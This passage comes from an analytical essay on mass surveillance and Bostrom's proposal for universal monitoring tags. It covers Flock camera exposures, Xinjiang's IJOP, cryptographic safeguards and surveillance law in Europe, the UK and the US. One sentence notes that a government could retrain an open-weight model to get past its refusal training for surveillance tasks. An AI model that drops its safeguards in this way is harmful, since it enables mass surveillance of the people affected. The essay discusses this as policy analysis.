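404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that in December 2025 anyone on the internet could watch at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras live, download 30 days of recordings and change the settings, all without a username or password. Condor cameras follow people rather than number plates and can zoom in on faces. The reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Benn Jordan, who discovered the exposure, used the footage to identify particular people. Flock told 404 Media that it had fixed "a limited misconfiguration on a very small number of devices", but did not explain the cause or say how many cameras it had affected.

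No criminal is reported to have used those feeds, but in Mexico City a hacker apparently did use surveillance cameras to help a drug cartel find informants. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), a person connected to the cartel told an FBI agent in 2018 that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy, picked out an FBI official and used the official's phone number to obtain call records and locations. The FBI said the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The FBI's case agent said the cartel used the information to intimidate potential witnesses and, in some instances, kill them.

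This account relies on a cartel associate and FBI staff, and it does not explain how the hacker gained access to the cameras. Bribing an operator would have worked as well as stealing a password. The distinction between insiders and intruders is unclear in other cases too. San Jose's police force dismissed an officer who had allegedly used Flock to find a domestic violence victim for her abuser.

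Schneier concludes in *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel* that the builders of a surveillance system cannot control who will use it, but its design can still limit what an intruder finds. Flock is cutting its recommended storage period from 30 days to seven, so an intruder would find about three-quarters less footage from agencies that adopt the shorter period. But deleting old recordings does not stop an intruder from watching live.

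Even a small yearly chance of a breach adds up in a permanent system. A national network with a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one in 30 years. The worst intruder for Bostrom's purpose would be one who could change the settings, as anyone could on the exposed Condor cameras. Someone planning a mass killing could then stop the system from flagging him, or send the police elsewhere with false alarms.

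### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

China built the closest real equivalent of AI-led preventive policing in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. The government was responding partly to real violence. Riots there killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor announced that it would build a program to collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Police in Xinjiang came to use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system supplied by the contractor's subsidiary.

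Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the best account of how the platform works. The organisation obtained the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The investigators did not log in or see the central system, so their findings show what officials had to collect and investigate, but not exactly how the platform selected suspects.

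The platform received data from checkpoints, cameras with facial recognition and devices that detect nearby phones. It tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials entered much of the remaining data during home visits, including residents' blood type and height to the centimetre.

Most of the behaviour that aroused suspicion had no clear connection with terrorism. The platform flagged people for using more electricity than normal, for using a phone registered to somebody else, or for leaving their registered area without police permission. The app classed 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and prompted officials to look out for people who often avoided using their front door. Having a relative with a new phone number could also lead to an investigation.

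According to a secret police bulletin from June 2017, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in part of southern Xinjiang in one week. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained this bulletin and three others, and The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives a fuller breakdown of the results.

| What happened to them | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities sent them to internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
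| The authorities were temporarily unable to deal with them | 5,508 | 23% |
| The police placed them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| The police detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Remainder | 419 | 2% |

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and described the camps as vocational training centres. James Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, judged the leak genuine. The two news organisations differ on whether the figures cover six days or seven, and that week may not have been typical.

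Still, the names equal about 0.19 per cent of the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the whole region, although the bulletin covers only part of it. That is nearly twice the rate assumed in the earlier worked example, in which a system flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people in a year.

In Xinjiang, though, the main problem was what the authorities considered dangerous, rather than false alarms. They treated private communication, foreign contacts and some peaceful religious practices as signs of danger. The platform found people who showed these signs, and more accurate software would have found more of them. A police database that The Intercept (2021) examined also labelled as terrorists some former residents who had applied for asylum abroad.

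Beijing credits its measures in Xinjiang with preventing any terrorist incident for three years. Even if that is true, it does not show that the surveillance platform could identify attackers, because the authorities were detaining a large part of the population at the same time. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central purpose of the data collection.

The platform also needed a great deal of police labour. The software flagged people to investigate, but officials did much of the data collection, which covered "everyone in every household", and nearly all of the work that followed, including investigating those people and filing reports. If each of that week's 24,412 names took two officials half a day, the work would have occupied about 4,900 people full time, not counting the staff of the checkpoints and camps.

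It is unclear how much of the selection required AI. Mulvenon said the platform substituted artificial intelligence for human judgement, but a simple rule can flag high electricity use or a phone used by someone other than its owner. A government could therefore build a similar system without waiting for better AI. Better AI would mainly reduce the number of officials the government needed.

### Fewer people to refuse

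Officials who carry out an order can also refuse it or expose it, as Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat. Suppose each person involved in an illegal operation has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is more than 99 per cent if the operation needs 500 people, 39 per cent if it needs 50, and 5 per cent if it needs five. Replacing most of the staff with AI would therefore make exposure much less likely.

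Other employees already provide a safeguard against misuse of surveillance, because they can notice and report it. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* says a colleague noticed when an officer in Orange City, Florida, kept looking up his former girlfriend's number plate. One of the NSA's cases began when a woman told another government employee that she thought her lover was listening to her calls, and the employee reported it. If an officer asked an AI agent to follow someone and summarise her day, no colleague would be watching him.

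However, the safeguard is unreliable. The police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife, and his deputy resigned after allegations that he had used the cameras to stalk her. The Stasi employed tens of thousands of people, and few refused to spy. In Xinjiang, the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, so their supervisors could identify anyone holding back. The calculation assumes independence, which disappears when everyone fears the same superior.

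Developers might prevent some misuse by training AI models to refuse certain requests. Suppliers can also forbid customers to use their models for mass surveillance, an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. But a government could avoid both restrictions by retraining an open-weight model to comply.

### Structured transparency

Some researchers think good design can provide most of the protection that refusal once did, and more reliably. Structured transparency uses technical and institutional design to restrict a system to answering approved questions and to require several parties' consent. It is one way to pursue the guarantees that Nielsen wants from "provably beneficial surveillance".

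The simplest measure is to disclose only alerts. If each tag analysed its own video and sent one ten-minute alert a year, the monitoring station would receive ten of its wearer's roughly 350,000 waking minutes. An officer could not browse a former partner's life. An intruder at the station would find much less to steal, but could still try to break into the tags.

Redaction, which Bostrom's vignette includes, is weak protection by itself against someone who knows the victim. A former husband, for example, will recognise her kitchen. Redaction works better if officers cannot choose whom to watch. Nearly all the stalkers described above began with a phone number, an email address or a number plate. Freedom officers would instead receive alerts. If the system assigned each alert at random among 770,000 reviewers, a particular officer would have a one in 770,000 chance of receiving any given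 alert.

Requiring several people's consent deliberately restores the ability to refuse. The parties could each hold part of the key that decrypts the recordings. For a two-person rule, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each party holding a different point elsewhere on the line. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because lines crossing the axis at any height can pass through a single point. Any two points fix the line and reveal the key. A three-person rule works the same way, using a curve that takes three points to fix.

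Suppose any three of five keyholders can unlock a recording, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request. The request would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If the other four always followed the chairman, it would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The method guarantees that two keyholders cannot unlock a recording, but it cannot make the five decide independently. Getting three approvals would also delay the police.

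Splitting a key in this way is called secret sharing. Other cryptographic tools offer different guarantees.

| Tool | What it guarantees | Which failures it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Too few keyholders cannot unlock the data | Employee abuse and break-ins |
| Secure multiparty computation | Several parties can calculate an agreed answer without seeing one another's data | Employee abuse and break-ins |
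| Homomorphic encryption | A computer can analyse encrypted data that its operator cannot read | Employee abuse and break-ins |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An operator can prove that a calculation followed a stated rule without revealing the data | Employee abuse, and secret rule changes if outsiders can demand the proof |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody can alter an old entry without outsiders noticing, if they keep a digital fingerprint of the log | Employee abuse, and break-ins after the fact |

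Secure multiparty computation suits watch-list matching well, because two agencies could use it to find the names on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. Interpreting continuous video while it stays encrypted is much harder. Homomorphic encryption can multiply the computing needed by thousands, and analysing unencrypted video at full detail already costs more than Bostrom's benchmark.

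The guarantees also cover only what passes through the system. An employee can photograph a screen or give a false reason for a search, and a tamper-evident log will store that reason without showing that it is false. None of the tools can be used to judge whether an approved question was reasonable.

### When the government changes the rules

The authorities in Xinjiang could have built every tool in the table into their platform and still sent the same people to the camps. The platform's operators were following the rules, because the government wanted those people found. A system that disclosed only alerts would still have disclosed the 24,412 names, and government-appointed keyholders would probably have approved their release.

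Governments in democracies can change a system's purpose too. Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse* (2026) cites reports that Flock's data has reached the US immigration authorities, and allegations that the cameras helped track a woman seeking an abortion. Neither use would have required breaking into the system, because Flock's cameras record every passing car and any police force with access can search the records for whatever it is investigating.

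Flock now lets communities restrict the offences for which outside agencies may search their cameras, and communities can also withdraw. A campaign group counted more than 50 agencies or communities that had cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or turned off their cameras since the start of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). Local control is a check on a national government, but Bostrom's system could not allow it, because attackers could prepare in any town that withdrew.

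Officials who can tell the system to look for a newly invented weapon can also tell it to look for protesters or members of a religion. Developers could build the list of targets permanently into the tags' hardware, but then the system could not look for weapons invented later. Publishing the list would let citizens see any improper addition, but attackers might also learn from it what to build.

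The best compromise may be to make every addition temporary and require approval from people whom the government cannot replace. They could include judges, opposition politicians and perhaps foreign inspectors, all with permission to see the secret list. A tag would accept new instructions only with enough of their digital signatures. A government that controlled the factories could still issue new tags that ignored the signatures, but it would have to replace billions of devices, which people would notice. That would give opponents some time to respond, though in a country without free courts or a free press they might not be able to use it.

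The risk of misuse under any such arrangement also accumulates over time. If a government willing to misuse the system had a 1 per cent chance of coming to power each year, the chance of at least one such government in 50 years would be about 40 per cent. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Trying to break the safeguards

A convincing trial would let people attack the safeguards while volunteers wore the tags. The organisers would test for employee abuse by secretly asking some staff to spy on volunteers who had agreed to it. These staff should include supervisors, administrators and auditors, because catching a patrol officer would be of little use if the system missed a police chief. Some should use borrowed logins or invent plausible reasons for their spying. The organisers would record how many of them the system caught, how much each one saw before being caught,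 and how many honest officers the system wrongly locked out.

Independent security teams would meanwhile try to break into the tags, the network and the monitoring station. They should have months, a large reward for success and permission to bribe staff with the organisers' money. The organisers should record separately whether the teams managed to watch one person, copy the archive or change what the system flags, since changing the flags could let an attacker through.

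To test whether the system could be turned to a new purpose, the organisers could send the operators an official-looking order to flag people for something plainly harmless, such as belonging to a choir. They would count how many keyholders refused, check whether engineers could carry out the order without them, and measure how long outside auditors took to find out. Some orders should cite a convincing emergency. A failure would be strong evidence against the design, but a pass would be much weaker evidence for it, because a keyholder who refuses during a trial does not risk prison.

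Finally, the organisers should switch the system off, have independent engineers confirm that the recordings are gone, and then ask a new team with full official powers to start it again. If the team succeeded within days, a later government could do the same. If it took years, the public would be safer from that government, but the system could not respond to a sudden invention, which is why Bostrom wants it on standby.

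## What the law allows in democracies

No democracy considered here could make everyone wear a freedom tag under its present law. But different laws govern recording people at home, filming passers-by and using software to judge behaviour, and some of these practices are already legal.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the sale and use of AI across the member states. Its Article 5 lists banned practices and has applied since February 2025. One of them is real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, which means identifying people at a distance, as they pass, from faces or other bodily features. Police may do this only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

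1. Searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
3. Finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A member state must first pass its own law permitting this. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use by the police. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application is rejected, they must stop at once and delete what they collected. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of somebody they are already looking for, and they cannot make a decision that harms a person legally based only on a match.

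The exception for terrorist threats does not fit Bostrom's attackers, because it requires a specific threat and a specific target. The argument for watching everyone is that nobody suspects these attackers beforehand.

The ban would not cover the main task of a freedom tag's software, which is to recognise what the wearer is doing. The authorities already know who is wearing each tag, and recognising an action without establishing anyone's identity is not biometric identification under the Act. The ban would apply if the tag also identified people the wearer passed in the street.

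Article 5 also bans using AI to predict whether somebody will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Under the Act's preamble, people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and characteristics such as nationality, debt or type of car cannot support a prediction by themselves. A government that used such characteristics alone to compile Bostrom's list of "individuals of heightened concern" would break this rule.

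It is less clear whether the ban covers software that monitors someone culturing bacteria and predicts an attack. The prediction would be based on conduct, which helps the government's case. But the Act expressly permits AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and there would be no such facts about an unsuspected person until the software raised an alert.

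Governments could also avoid Article 5 because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state could therefore put its intelligence service in charge of the monitoring stations, though other laws would still apply.

### Germany's two new laws

Germany has recently used some of the freedom that the AI Act leaves to member states. Its revised Federal Police Act came into force on 28 October 2026, according to CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026). According to ZDFheute's *Die Bundespolizei darf jetzt KI und Gesichtserkennung nutzen*, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to vote again in September because the first vote in July fell short of the required majority of all members.

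Germany's federal police may now use live facial recognition at stations, airports and other places they are responsible for. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that there must be an urgent danger to the state or to an individual. During the debate, supporters mentioned the search for an abducted child.

The same law lets the police use software that searches video for movements suggesting a crime, such as drawing back a fist or pulling out a knife. CILIP notes that the governing coalition added this power and the one for facial recognition at the last minute. Of all the powers described here, this one most resembles the freedom tag, because the software analyses behaviour and doesn't need a suspect. But the power applies only in places under the federal police's control, and ZDFheute's examples are of violence about to happen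 rather than preparations weeks earlier.

Fakti.bg's *Germany significantly expands police powers* quotes Clara Bünger, a member of parliament for the Left party, who imagined a passenger pacing the platform because the train is two hours late, and software that wrongly flags the passenger as a pickpocket. It also quotes Markus Thiel, a professor of public law at the police academy in Münster. He accepted that AI could seriously violate people's rights and that citizens cannot see how such systems process their data. But he thought the police needed these tools and that good design could make them acceptable.

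On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a second law by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to the official record, Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The law gives the intelligence services new powers to intercept communications and match biometric data. Under certain conditions, the domestic service may also secretly enter homes and act against weapons or explosives, although only the police may make arrests. dpa-AFX's *Geheimdienste erhalten mehr Befugnisse im Inland und Ausland* (2026) adds that a panel including former judges will check the legality of some measures in advance.

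A late amendment protects confidential conversations with an AI from surveillance as strongly as conversations between people, according to taz's *BND und Verfassungsschutz*. Three opposition parties predicted that the Federal Constitutional Court would strike down the domestic service's new powers. Marc Henrichmann, of the governing Christian Democrats, replied that the service may intervene only when the police cannot. Bünger accused the coalition of preparing a "turnkey surveillance state" for the far-right AfD. Bostrom uses almost the same term for the danger.

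Neither law would permit cameras that run all day in everybody's home, and Germany's constitution would probably forbid them. In 2004 the Constitutional Court ruled that officers bugging a home must stop listening when a conversation enters the "core area" of private life, such as intimate talk between close relatives. The court based this on human dignity, which the constitution protects even from amendment. In 2010 it added that the state may not record everything citizens do in exercising their freedom, and treated this limit as part of the country's constitutional identity. Blurring the footage, as Bostrom's system does, might not satisfy the court, because software has to process an intimate scene before blurring it.

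### Keeping records on everybody

Several European governments have required phone and internet companies to store records of whom every customer contacts and from where. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down an EU directive requiring this in 2014. Two years later, in *Tele2 Sverige*, it held that member states may not order the general and indiscriminate retention of such records to fight crime.

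In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the court made an exception for serious threats to national security that are genuine and either present or foreseeable. A government must have solid grounds for believing it faces such a threat. Its order must be limited in time, but it can renew the order if the threat continues. A court or independent body must be able to review the order. In a 2022 ruling on an Irish murder case, the court refused to extend the exception to serious crime. That year it also rejected a German law that would have required location data to be kept for four weeks and other records for ten.

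The 2020 judgment also allowed software to search everybody's records for suspicious patterns, but only during the same kind of threat. The software's criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act on it. A freedom officer could do this check. But the possibility that somebody will one day invent a terrible weapon is probably too vague to count as a present or foreseeable threat. The court has also said that general retention may not become systematic.

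Governments can still prolong an exception by renewing it. France's highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that terrorism and other dangers justified general retention of communications data, and the government has since repeatedly renewed its retention order. A government that believed in the vulnerable world hypothesis could make a similar argument for repeated renewals.

A state-issued tag might avoid much of this case law, because the judgments concern duties that governments impose on companies. In 2020 the court accepted that the EU's electronic privacy directive does not apply where a state intercepts communications itself without imposing such duties. If tags sent their footage straight to an intelligence agency, the main legal limits on the agency would be its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Police who received the footage would also have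 to follow an EU law on data protection in law enforcement.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search private messages for child abuse images and for adults grooming children. This is the closest the EU has come to requiring monitoring software on everyone's phone. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so a service would have to examine it on one of their phones. Once the software was installed, a government could ask for it to look for something else.

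Both institutions that must agree on the law have backed away from that version. The European Parliament's 2023 position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and would have limited orders to people or groups with a suspected link to abuse. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a text that dropped compulsory scanning but would let companies scan voluntarily. Almost everyone wants to stop child abuse, and the images are easier to recognise than preparations for an unknown weapon. The institutions' reluctance even in this case suggests that compulsory tags would face much stronger opposition in ordinary times.

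### The European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including the UK and every EU member. Article 8 protects private life, but a state may interfere with it if the law permits this and it is necessary in a democratic society, for example to prevent crime. The European Court of Human Rights therefore assesses whether a government's reasons and safeguards are good enough, and it has not banned any surveillance technology outright.

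The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. They arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of live cameras. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. The European court found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. It did not decide how far police could use the same technology against serious crime.

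*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) is more useful to supporters of population monitoring. It concerned bulk interception, in which British intelligence collected huge quantities of communications passing through cables and searched them with "selectors", such as email addresses. The court accepted that states may do this to find threats, including previously unknown ones. It considered the intrusion greater at each stage, from collection through automatic filtering to an analyst reading someone's messages, and required safeguards throughout.

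The UK lost for three reasons. A minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. Warrant applications had not described the categories of selectors, and selectors tied to a particular person had needed no prior internal approval. Parliament had already replaced that system with one in which a judicial commissioner must approve the minister's decision.

A government could model the High-tech Panopticon on this judgment. Software would filter the footage, officers would see only what it flagged, and an independent body would approve the list of dangerous activities. But the judgment concerned bulk interception directed mainly at international communications. Filming everyone in their own homes is far more intrusive, and good procedures would not make it proportionate. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court held that it was disproportionate to force a service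 to weaken encryption for all its users in order to read a few suspects' messages.

### Facial recognition in the UK

The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not stop its police from using live facial recognition. No statute deals specifically with the practice. The police rely on general powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies, a combination the government calls a "patchwork".

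In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch-list and where to place the cameras. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, made a similar complaint about the Metropolitan Police. Police in London had stopped Thompson, a community worker, by mistake after the software matched him to a picture of his brother.

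The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The Metropolitan Police's policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets out who may go on a watch-list and requires officers to assess the effect on people's rights each time. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary use.

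The claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the arrests justify scanning millions of innocent people. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the case was set to go to appeal.

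The judgment still shows that a freedom tag would go far beyond what British courts have approved. The police immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match the watch-list, and they need a reason for choosing each place. A tag would not be limited to a watch-list or a chosen place, and its operators would want to keep the footage.

The UK government plans to set out rules for police use of biometrics in law. In November 2026 it promised a law that would let police use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Police Reform Bill would introduce the framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

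The plan restricts today's cameras, but the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) also proposes that the framework support the adoption of "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". The government intends to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, as Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports, although many respondents to the government's consultation wanted its use to be exceptional. Jasleen Chaggar, senior legal and policy officer at Big Brother Watch, objects in the group's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition* that the cameras treat every passer-by as a suspect. A universal tag would treat everyone as a suspect all day, not only when they pass a camera.

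### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and describe specifically what officers will search. Making people wear a tag would almost certainly count as a search, because the Supreme Court held in *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015) that a state conducts a search when it attaches a tracking device to someone's body without consent. A court could not issue an ordinary warrant to monitor the whole population, because there is no probable cause to suspect everybody.

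Under the "third-party doctrine", which the US Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, the Constitution generally did not protect information that people gave to companies, such as their bank and telephone records. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone location records on a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The court held by five votes to four that this was a search, because such records reveal so much about a person's life and people can hardly avoid creating them. It added that its decision did not call into question ordinary tools such as security cameras.

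For six months in 2020, planes photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore once a second, for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, which is far less than a tag records, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house. In June 2021 a federal appeals court decided by eight votes to seven that looking through these images was a search, and that the programme was probably unconstitutional without a warrant. It reasoned that police could work out who the dots were by combining the images with other information.

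The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019 and left with $195,000. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company search its records for every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 accounts. The police then asked for more data on nine of them, and later for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.

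Six of the nine justices held that the police had searched Chatrie when they obtained his location from Google. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Carpenter* had concerned location records covering days or months, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). *Chatrie* involved only two hours of records, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), so the government can no longer assume that short periods are exempt.

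The court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, and left the questions of probable cause and particularity to the lower courts, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Their answer will affect other searches that start without a suspect. If a court may authorise a search of everyone who was near a robbery, officials could ask for a search of everyone who bought a certain chemical. But police use a geofence warrant to investigate a crime that has already happened, whereas a freedom tag would search everyone in case somebody was preparing one.

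### Data the government can buy

American agencies can buy some of this information without a warrant. Many phone apps collect their users' locations and pass them to data brokers, who sell them to advertisers, investors and government agencies. A 1986 statute restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover most brokers. Agencies have argued that buying data that is also on sale to others is not a search.

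In a report declassified in June 2023, a panel advising the director of national intelligence observed that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and similar products had done the same without its involvement. Purchased data is no substitute for a tag, because brokers cannot sell footage of somebody's kitchen. But it can show who visited a laboratory, a mosque or a clinic, and AI makes it much cheaper to search such data for the whole population.

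The House of Representatives voted in April 2024 to require a warrant or court order for much of this data, but the Senate never voted on the bill. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own authorities. *Chatrie* weakens the agencies' argument, since the majority rejected the idea that people give up any claim to privacy when they share their location with a company. But Google was complying with a warrant, so the court did not have to decide whether the same reasoning applies when a company sells the data voluntarily.

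### A supplier's refusal

The limits of American surveillance law became important in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of the models. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then formally declared its products a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon ordered them removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives this chronology.

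Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside the designation under one of them, which defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge ruled that this definition did not describe a company enforcing the restrictions in its contract.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. That law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest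 of the federal government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

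Both rulings depended on the meaning of "supply-chain risk", so they did not settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to monitor Americans. Allowing "all lawful use" would leave that question to existing law, which has a gap for purchased data. Anthropic's restriction could therefore forbid surveillance that no statute clearly prohibits.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that a company's policy is a poor substitute for a law. A company can change its mind, be replaced by a more willing supplier, or lose business for refusing, as Anthropic has. A law would bind the agency whichever model it used. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal may delay a programme or make it public.

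### After a mass-casualty attack

These laws reflect a world in which attacks have killed at most thousands. The European Convention allows a state to suspend some rights, including the right to private life, during a war or other public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state must notify the Council of Europe, may do only what the situation strictly requires, and cannot suspend the ban on torture.

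Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, an emergency must already exist or be imminent before a state can suspend the right to privacy. Bostrom wants states to build the system years before anyone invents the weapon, so they could not rely on emergency powers. By the time they could, it might be too late to manufacture the tags.

European courts have usually accepted a government's claim that there is an emergency, but have examined the measures it takes in response. After 11 September 2001 the UK suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 its highest court accepted by eight votes to one that there was an emergency, but held that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. By then, some of the detainees had been in custody for three years. France declared a state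 of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, when parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

The US Constitution has no clause that suspends the Fourth Amendment in an emergency, but what counts as a reasonable search can change with the danger. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks intended to find drugs, but said the Constitution would almost certainly allow an appropriately tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. In 2006 a federal appeals court upheld random bag searches on the New York subway, partly because they were brief and passengers could avoid them by leaving. Monitoring by compulsory tag is neither brief nor avoidable, though a judge might rule differently on tags worn for a week in a city where someone was known to be preparing a pathogen.

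The table shows what it would take to remove the main legal obstacle in each place permanently.

| Legal order | Main obstacle to a universal tag | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's charter | A treaty change approved by every member state |
| Germany | The protected core of private life | No amendment could do so, only a new constitution |
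| United Kingdom | The European Convention and the lack of any statute authorising a tag | An ordinary Act of Parliament, which judges could criticise but not strike down |
| United States | The Fourth Amendment | A new interpretation by five justices, or an amendment backed by two-thirds of Congress and 38 states |

The UK therefore has the weakest formal barrier and Germany the strongest. After an attack that killed millions, legislators might readily vote for measures that now look impossible to pass. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the 11 September attacks, and only one senator voted against it.

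A legal limit on surveillance can fail while still in force if officials and judges interpret it too loosely. The NSA's phone-records programme relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials and judges read that word to cover nearly everybody's calls, and most citizens did not know. In 2015, nine years after a secret court first approved the programme, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

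Temporary laws offer some protection, because legislators have to vote to keep them. Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly and let it lapse in March 2020, more than 18 years after the September 11 attacks.
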